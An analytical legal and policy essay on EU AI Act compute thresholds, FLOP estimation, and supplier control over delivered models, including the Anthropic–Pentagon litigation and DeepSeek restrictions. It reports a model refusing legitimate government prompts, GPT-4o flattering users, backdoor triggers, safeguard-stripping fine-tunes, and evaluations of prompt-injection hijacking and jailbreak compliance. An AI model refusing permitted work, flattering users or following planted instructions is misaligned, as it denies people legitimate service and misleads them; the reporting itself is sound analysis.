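Only a general-purpose AI model can be a systemic-risk model. The Act's requirement of "significant generality" does not specify anything a provider can measure, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add an indicative criterion. A model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Like the guidelines on AI systems, these are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

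The threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission says the same of a model that only generates songs from prompts and lyrics, which is roughly what Suno offers. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it is versatile.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the draft with the final text and reports that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The new threshold is meant to match the compute used to train a model with about a billion parameters on a lot of data, but the match is only approximate. Among the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds the threshold at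 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while one with 3.8 billion falls below it at 7.5 × 10²². The smaller model was trained on about 11 times as much text.

### Notification above 10²⁵ FLOP

The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk tier if the Commission decides it belongs there or if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

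The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the training-compute threshold or learning that the model will meet it. Because companies reserve chips long before they use them, the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model exists. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute during training and after release. The notification gives the total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explains how the provider calculated it.

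Read literally, Article 52 also applies to a model below 10²⁵ FLOP that matches the best models. But the European Commission says in its published FAQ that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify it unless it has designated their model. Providers can rely on that in practice, although the Court of Justice could read the article differently.

### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and must present arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

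The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider should supply benchmark results, or forecasts if training is unfinished, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the amount of data and the tools the model will use. The Commission compares the model with the best ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than for one at 10²⁶.

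A company normally wants its model to look capable, but here it benefits from a low score, which weak prompting can easily produce. Officials should therefore give more weight to benchmarks that others can rerun.

A provider may also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that the provider must keep managing a risk even when it is under control. It is hard to think of a model that is as capable as the best in the world and would be harmless without safeguards, so this argument will rarely succeed.

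The Commission must show the provider a draft before it rejects the arguments. The provider must meet the systemic-risk duties in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model that has not reached 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, has seven criteria:

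- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or related figures such as its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
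- the number of registered end users

*Recital 111* of the EU AI Act calls for an overall assessment, so passing 10,000 business users does not by itself decide whether a model is designated. Suppose a model took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, has 30,000 European business customers and matches the leading models at operating a computer without supervision. Its reach, benchmark results and autonomy all support designation, and only its training compute weighs against it. If the same model performed no better than the leading models of two years earlier, its popularity would be a weak basis for designation, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

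The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. But if a provider crossed 10²⁵ FLOP and failed to notify the Commission, its duties date from the crossing and it risks a fine.

Officials have little guidance on how to weigh the seven criteria. In *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February that, according to an internal document, the Commission had given low priority to further rules on the criteria. A designation decision should therefore record the evidence on every criterion, including those that weigh against the decision.

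### Which operations count

The European Commission has providers count computation differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly contributed to changing the weights. For the 10²⁵ threshold, it generally counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including computation before and after the main training run.

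| Counts towards 10²⁵ | Need not count |
|---|---|
| The main training run, fine-tuning and anything else that changes the weights | Tests of the finished model, such as safety evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including samples thrown away | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or starts from | Training a parent model that this one learns to imitate, a method called *distillation* |
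| | Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers |
| | Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something |

Providers could exploit some of these exclusions. For example, a provider close to the threshold could publish its synthetic data and then leave out the compute used to generate it, but this would also give its competitors the data.

### Two ways to estimate the total

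A provider can work from the hardware. If it used *N* chips for *L* seconds, each chip has a theoretical peak of *H* operations per second, and the chips achieved a share *U* of that peak on average, the total is

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the training took about 10²³ FLOP. Chips run faster at lower precision, but the Commission counts operations equally at any precision. An examiner must therefore use the peak speed for the number format the developer used, or the result could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

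The other method starts from the model. For a language model with *P* parameters trained on *D* tokens,

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to change the weights takes about four more.

The formula ignores the work of comparing each token with the others in the text, which grows with the length of the text. The Commission says this work is negligible if the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, which is true of practically every large model. This condition appears to be a mistake, because the 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues that the Commission cites compares the length of the text with the model's *width*, the number of values that represent each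 token inside it. A model with 70 billion parameters might have a width of about 8,000. On texts of 100,000 tokens, the ignored work would then roughly double the total. Developers usually train on texts that long only for a small part of the run, but anyone checking an estimate should ask how large that part was.

Providers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the reported total is between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could therefore be on either side of the threshold. A provider in that range would be wise to notify, since an unnecessary notification is a much smaller burden than a fine.

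### Worked examples

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is below the threshold, even with 30% added. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which is clearly above it.

Later training can push the first model over. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and training changes the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The Commission's guidelines do not mention the technique by name, but their general rules cover it. The weight changes count, and so, on the natural reading, does generating the attempts, because they are private data that a model wrote for its own training. Suppose the model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on 6 trillion of them:

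| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.30 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the chosen attempts | 6 × 70 billion × 6 trillion | 2.52 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the chosen attempts | 2 × 70 billion × 6 trillion | 0.84 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing the discarded attempts | 2 × 70 billion × 4 trillion | 0.56 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | | 10.22 × 10²⁴ |

The total is just over 10²⁵. Without the discarded attempts it would be 9.66 × 10²⁴, and the provider would not have to notify.

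The rule is less clear when a company develops one trained model in two directions. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider makes from one main training run as the same model. If the company spends 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a coding version of the first model and the same amount on a medical version, each version has used 8.3 × 10²⁴ in total. Counted as one model, the two have used 1.03 × 10²⁵. The Commission's definition of a model supports counting them together, but neither version benefited from the other's training, and the general rule counts only computation that contributed to capabilities.

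Many large models use only part of their network for each token. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, a small component sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The formula 6 × *P* × *D* is for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other models, the Commission counts the operations performed, so *P* has to be the number of *active* parameters, those that process a given token. If a model has 400 billion parameters but only 40 billion are active, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An examiner who used the total parameter count from the weights file would get a figure ten times too high and wrongly put the model above the threshold.

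Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold. Suppose the dense 400-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens to train a 30-billion-parameter student. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 1.8 × 10²⁴, for a total of 9.8 × 10²⁴. The 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the larger model does not count toward the student's total.

### When someone else modifies the model

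A company that fine-tunes another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

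For the dense 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens of further training. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which this model reaches after 1.4 trillion tokens. A company that trains it on 2 trillion tokens would be a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure. Anyone planning a large modification should ask the original developer for that figure first.

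A modifier that crosses the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The documentation need only cover the modification.

The one-third rule is a sensible measure of changes in capability but a poor measure of changes in risk. Fine-tuning a model to ignore its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the original computation, yet may change the risk more than training it on trillions of tokens of extra text would. The rule is only indicative, so the European Commission could still treat the person responsible as a provider. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed a third, and a company that relied on this could fairly complain if it were treated as a provider anyway.

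### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York legislature originally passed a version with a test based on training cost, but amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the act's scope close to that of California's.

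| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test | None | More than $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million a year for the main duties |
| Below the line | The Commission can designate a model | No designation | No designation |
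| Above the line | The provider can rebut the presumption | No rebuttal | No rebuttal |

The American laws cover neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor the 400-billion-parameter model in the examples. The larger model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

SB 53 counts the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It also counts integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, so a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model is normally not covered, however much it changes the model. In the EU, the same start-up would have to compare its own computation with the total used to train the original model.

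California's revenue test counts the revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but has less than $500 million in revenue still has to publish a basic report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. Revenue indicates which developers can afford compliance staff, which is a fair reason to vary the duties, but it does not measure what a model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no products could train one of the most capable models and still face only the lighter duties.

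The American rules are easier to apply because an official needs only two numbers, but they give the official no way to correct the result when those numbers lead to the wrong one.

### Estimates by outsiders

Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimates the training compute of hundreds of models, including many whose developers have not disclosed it. When a company has disclosed the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch uses the same kind of formula as the Commission. Otherwise it may work from the number of chips and the length of the training run, filling gaps with press reports, executives' remarks and typical utilisation rates. If those are missing too, it can compare the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose training compute is known.

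The hardware method's estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation rate. Suppose a company reveals only that it trained a model for 7 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second each. The total is 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation and 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 50%. Both rates are plausible, but they put the model on opposite sides of the EU threshold.

Epoch labels its estimates "confident" if they could be off by a factor of roughly three, "likely" if by ten, and "speculative" if by thirty. With a confident estimate of 2 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be anywhere from about 7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵. On that evidence, an official should ask the company for its records but not yet make a finding. An estimate of 2 × 10²⁶ with the same margin would be strong evidence that the model had crossed the EU threshold.

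Estimates of training computation based on benchmarks need more care because they reverse the Act's inference from computation to capability. An official who relied on one would in effect be classifying the model by its benchmark scores. The Act allows this, but through designation under Annex XIII.

### Is compute a good proxy?

The best argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the total before training starts, when nobody can yet measure the model's capabilities. The European Commission adds that the total combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

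A large training run is also hard to hide. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about a month on 10,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40% utilisation. The chip supplier, the data centre's owner and the electricity company would all notice activity on that scale. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data weaken this argument somewhat, because a company can generate the training text on many smaller groups of machines, including those that normally serve its customers. An auditor who checks only the main training run could miss the computation that takes a model over the threshold.

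The argument against using a compute threshold is that capability also depends on other things. Better data and training methods produce a stronger model from the same number of operations, and distillation transfers abilities that were developed with someone else's compute. The Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The training total leaves out computation at answer time, which also affects what a model can do. If a model solves a problem in 5% of independent attempts, a user who runs it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of at least one correct answer. If software can recognise success, as with finding a working attack on a program, that user has a far more capable tool than one would expect from the training total. Annex XIII comes closer to capturing this because it lets officials consider a model's autonomy and tools.

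These objections are strong against using compute alone to classify models, but much weaker against using it to decide which companies must report first. A provider whose model is wrongly classified under the threshold has a strong incentive to say so and holds the evidence to prove it. Nobody has the same incentive to report a dangerous model below the threshold, so the Commission has to find it. To do that, the Commission needs staff who test models below 10²⁵ FLOP, and it would help if it said in advance which results would lead to designation.

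## Deciding whether a supplier still controls a delivered model

Companies and governments that buy an AI model often worry that its developer could later change it, switch it off or make it refuse a task. A supplier has four possible means of control:

- *Replacing the weights.* A new version may behave differently from the one the customer tested.
- *Cutting off access.* The supplier can close an account or shut down the servers.
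- *Changing the surrounding system.* Filters and standing instructions affect what reaches the model and what the user sees.
- *Training behaviour into the weights.* The supplier does this before delivery and needs no connection afterwards. The behaviour may be open, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, or hidden. A model with a *backdoor*, for example, behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input.

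How many of these the supplier still has depends mostly on where the model runs.

| | Service on the supplier's servers | Copy on the customer's isolated network | Openly published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the weights | At any time | Only if the customer installs a new version | Only for users who download a new version |
| Cut off access | At once | Not to the installed copy, but the supplier can withhold new versions | No |
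| Change the filters | At any time | Only if the customer installs the change | No, because users choose their own |
| Trained-in behaviour | Present | Present, and the customer may be unable to retrain the model | Present, but users can fine-tune the model |

A hosted service also depends on whoever can give the supplier orders. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order effectively shut the models down worldwide. A copy already running on an isolated network would have kept working.

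Many deliveries don't fit neatly into one column of the table. For instance, a cloud company may run the model for the customer while the developer has no access to the servers. An examiner should find out who holds the administrator accounts, whether the machines can connect to the developer, and who approves new versions. The examiner should also read the software around the model, because even an isolated copy will stop working if that software checks for a licence that expires.

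Isolating a delivered model does not protect against a backdoor, and testing offers little protection because there can be too many possible triggers to try. For example, a trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could be any of 10²⁰ sequences.

### The Pentagon's two designations

All four means of control came up in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On 26 February, Anthropic refused to drop the two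 prohibitions.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth made formal determinations on 3 March under two statutes, which, as Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court, give him separate powers. The statutes define the risk differently:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
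|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation set aside on 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld on 25 September 2026 |

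### What the courts knew about Claude

The technical case for both designations came largely from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also mentioned possible backdoors, and "drift", by which he meant that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Another of his concerns was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation.

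Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin summarised them in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026):

- Anthropic hands over the model and afterwards cannot access it, alter it or shut it down.
- The weights do not change by themselves. To update Claude, Anthropic must train a new model that replaces the old one.
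- The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.
- The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance exists only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it.

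These statements came from the company with the most to gain, but the government offered no evidence against them, although the Pentagon could inspect its own systems. The government's account also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, his second declaration discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually told the court that it feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

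That made the allegation much harder to test, because an engineer can check whether a supplier has a connection to a server, but nobody can inspect a model that does not exist yet. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic.

### The California ruling

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, though many summaries treat this as a free-speech case. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, denied the company due process, exceeded its authority under § 3252 and acted arbitrarily.

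The technical evidence mattered most for due process. Judge Lin held that the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude works and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if it had received notice. Evidence that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install it also persuaded her that no emergency justified skipping notice.

The question of control mattered less elsewhere in Judge Lin's ruling. She read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts, such as inserting malicious code, and not at a company that openly insists on contract terms. She wrote that she would have reached this conclusion even without the statement from Anthropic's head of public sector. Her free-speech ruling relied mainly on what officials had written and when. For example, Michael emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with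 a belief that the company might sabotage American weapons.

Judge Lin acknowledged that courts owe the government deference on national security, but found no basis for the designation even with maximum deference. Many suppliers of defence software could try to slip a harmful function into an update, and she found that Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and voiced its objections.

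### The appeals court ruling

A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, relied on behaviour trained into the model, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic could access the Pentagon's computers. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that these had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users more than once.

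Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". The majority held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though it accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions.

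The point about updates is sound. A military that kept the same model for years would fall behind, so it needs the next version, and the supplier decides how to train it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* similarly argues that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk without any intent to sabotage. The America First Policy Institute, which published it, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal. But every company that trains models for the Pentagon has this power. Anthropic differed from the others because it refused to accept a contract term, which is not a fact about the model.

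The evidence from past refusals is also limited. In the one episode Judge Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. This shows that training can block legitimate government work, but not that Claude Gov would refuse a military task. The Pentagon could have tested whether it would by giving Claude Gov a realistic set of the disputed tasks and counting the refusals.

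The majority also treated the dispute over the military operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would perform. This confuses a contractual limit with a technical one. A supplier that thinks a customer has broken the contract can complain, sue or decline to renew, but none of these stops a model that is already installed. They do threaten the supply of future versions, so the Pentagon had a problem, though one that would take effect more slowly than a shutdown in mid-operation.

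Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive and deceptive acts because it follows verbs such as "sabotage" in the list. On her reading, the law does not apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The majority's best answer is that § 4713 refers to "any person" where the older statute refers to "an adversary", but that difference concerns who acts, not what "manipulate" means.

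### Technical fact and deference

The two courts disagreed very little about how Claude works. Neither found that Anthropic could interfere with an installed copy, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. The courts chose different technical proxies because they applied different statutes. Judge Lin looked for signs that Anthropic might secretly subvert a system, while the D.C. Circuit asked whether the company's ordinary training could deny the Pentagon a function it wanted.

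Much of the remaining disagreement between the courts comes from how far each deferred to Hegseth. Both statutes allow a designation only if "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. One such measure would have been to keep the tested version of Claude Gov and refuse any replacement that failed the Pentagon's tests. Judge Lin found only boilerplate on this point and held that Hegseth had not made the reasoned determination that § 3252 requires. The majority in Washington accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude.

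The same three judges had refused in April to suspend the designation, in an order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". The September ruling likewise left Hegseth to balance the risks of a new technology. That ruling is therefore good authority on how much discretion § 4713 gives a Secretary, but it does little to show that Anthropic controls the copies of Claude it has delivered.

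On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. The § 4713 designation stands until the court acts. Anthropic's win in California does not affect it because, as the government argued in a filing quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026), the designation and the action challenged in California are "distinct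 agency actions".

### DeepSeek's app and DeepSeek's weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models both as a hosted service and as weights that anyone can download. The two carry different risks, but official restrictions do not always distinguish between them.

The early restrictions on DeepSeek mostly addressed its service, which stores users' data in China. On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. Five days later, Australia told federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from their systems. It cited the amount of data the company collects and the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data.

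If an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on an isolated network, the company receives no prompts and cannot replace the model or switch it off. Weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, although an agent built on them could if the agency connected it to the internet.

Other concerns remain wherever the weights run. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined these in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, published in September 2025. It downloaded three DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so its security results describe the weights and not the app. CAISI reported three main problems:

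- *Hijacking.* Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted in material they were working on.
- *Weak safeguards.* With a common technique for bypassing safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.
- *Political content.* The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did.

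The first two are serious defects, but they do not give DeepSeek control, since anyone can plant an instruction or bypass a safeguard. Hijacking matters most to an agency whose AI agents read outside email or web pages, and much less to one that uses the model only to summarise its own files. The political content comes closer to supplier influence because it persists in the weights without any connection to China, but the test does not show whether DeepSeek put it there deliberately or the model learned it from its training data.

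CAISI's parent department promotes American AI, so CAISI's choice of tests deserves some scrutiny. But other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the tests, which they could not do with Claude Gov.

An order restricting DeepSeek should state whether it covers the service, the weights or both, and give reasons for each. The word "products" in Australia's order is broad enough to include downloaded weights, but the order's stated reason, data collection, does not apply to a copy that sends no data back to DeepSeek.

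## Keeping a determination valid as models change

CAISI published its evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, one day after DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp. The results were still correct for the models CAISI had tested, but an agency choosing a DeepSeek model that October had to decide whether they also applied to V3.2-Exp.

A finding about a particular model can go out of date in four ways:

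- *The company replaces the model.* The finding remains true of the old weights, but most people now use different ones.
- *The model changes under the same name.* On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users so much that the company began to reverse the update three days later. Two people who tested "GPT-4o" a week apart could honestly have reported opposite results.
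- *The technique changes.* The US Copyright Office's reasoning about Midjourney starts from a grid of random noise. The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 produces a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes text. Whether the user controls the picture is still the right question, but the Office's explanation of why a Midjourney user does not would need rewriting.
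- *The proxy stops tracking the concern.* Officials can count training operations as accurately as ever, but the count tells them less about capability once developers find better methods or move computation elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing compute thresholds and finds that none of them attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when it answers.

A new test is usually enough for a new version of a model, but a new technique may also require a new explanation. If the proxy has failed, more testing won't help, because the test will accurately measure something that no longer bears on the determination.

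### How quickly findings go out of date

| Determination | What it concerned | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office letter on Midjourney, 21 February 2023 | Pictures made by mid-September 2022 | Version 4 in November 2022, version 5 in March 2023, the "Vary Region" editing tool in August 2023, version 7 in April 2025 |
| Munich judgment against OpenAI, 11 November 2025 | GPT-4 (released March 2023) and GPT-4o (released May 2024) | OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025 and GPT-4o in February 2026 |
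| Munich judgment against Suno, 31 July 2026 | Versions 3.5 (May 2024) and 4 (November 2024) | Version 4.5 in May 2025, version 5 in September 2025 |
| EU systemic-risk threshold, enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ FLOP, agreed in December 2023 | At least 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025 |

Faster decisions would help less than one might expect. The Copyright Office ruled on *Zarya of the Dawn* in five months, but Midjourney released a new version during that time and another three weeks after the ruling. A contested lawsuit cannot realistically keep up with releases that frequent.

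A finding about an old model can still be useful because compensation for past infringement depends on what that model contained. GEMA's case against OpenAI therefore still mattered after OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT. Problems arise when someone uses such a finding to decide what a company may do next.

Epoch AI counts 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. It does not count releases built on the same model separately, though its list includes OpenAI's o1 and o3, which it thinks were probably built on an earlier frontier model. It marks only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch cannot confidently rule them out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the true number is now certainly higher.

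Forecasts of the number of models vary widely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Comparing such figures requires checking whether they include fine-tuned versions, unreleased models and models whose training compute is only a guess.

### What 10²⁵ FLOP bought in 2023

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years the capability that once took 10²⁵ FLOP takes

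*C* = 10²⁵ / *gᵗ*

The usual way to estimate *g* is to pick a level of capability, find the models that have reached it, and measure how quickly the smallest training run among them shrinks. In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, arrives at the figure in its title. Over the three years from December 2023 to December 2026, these rates give:

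| Yearly gain | Compute now needed for what took 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2 times (Ho's low end) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10²² |
| 50 times (Ho's high end) | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

A developer could now match a 2023 systemic-risk model with, at a best guess, a thousandth of the compute. That is about 10²² FLOP, a tenth of the 10²³ FLOP threshold above which the Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose.

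An official should not put much weight on that result. The data behind the yearly rates is thin and noisy. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that would be a 5¹²-fold gain in compute efficiency, or more than 200 million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns against this kind of extrapolation. Developers also tune their models to benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

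The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help large models more than small ones. In the paper's comparison, which Epoch AI cites, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The calculation above takes a rate measured largely on big training runs and applies it down to 10²² FLOP, where the gains may be smaller. The paper's results imply a gain of only about 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation from experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸.

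Training a one-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²² FLOP. Before a legislator relies on the best guess, somebody should check it by producing a model of roughly that size that performs as well as GPT-4 did in 2023, without having copied its abilities from a larger model. The low end of the range is a safer basis for a legal rule, and even that means an eightfold fall.

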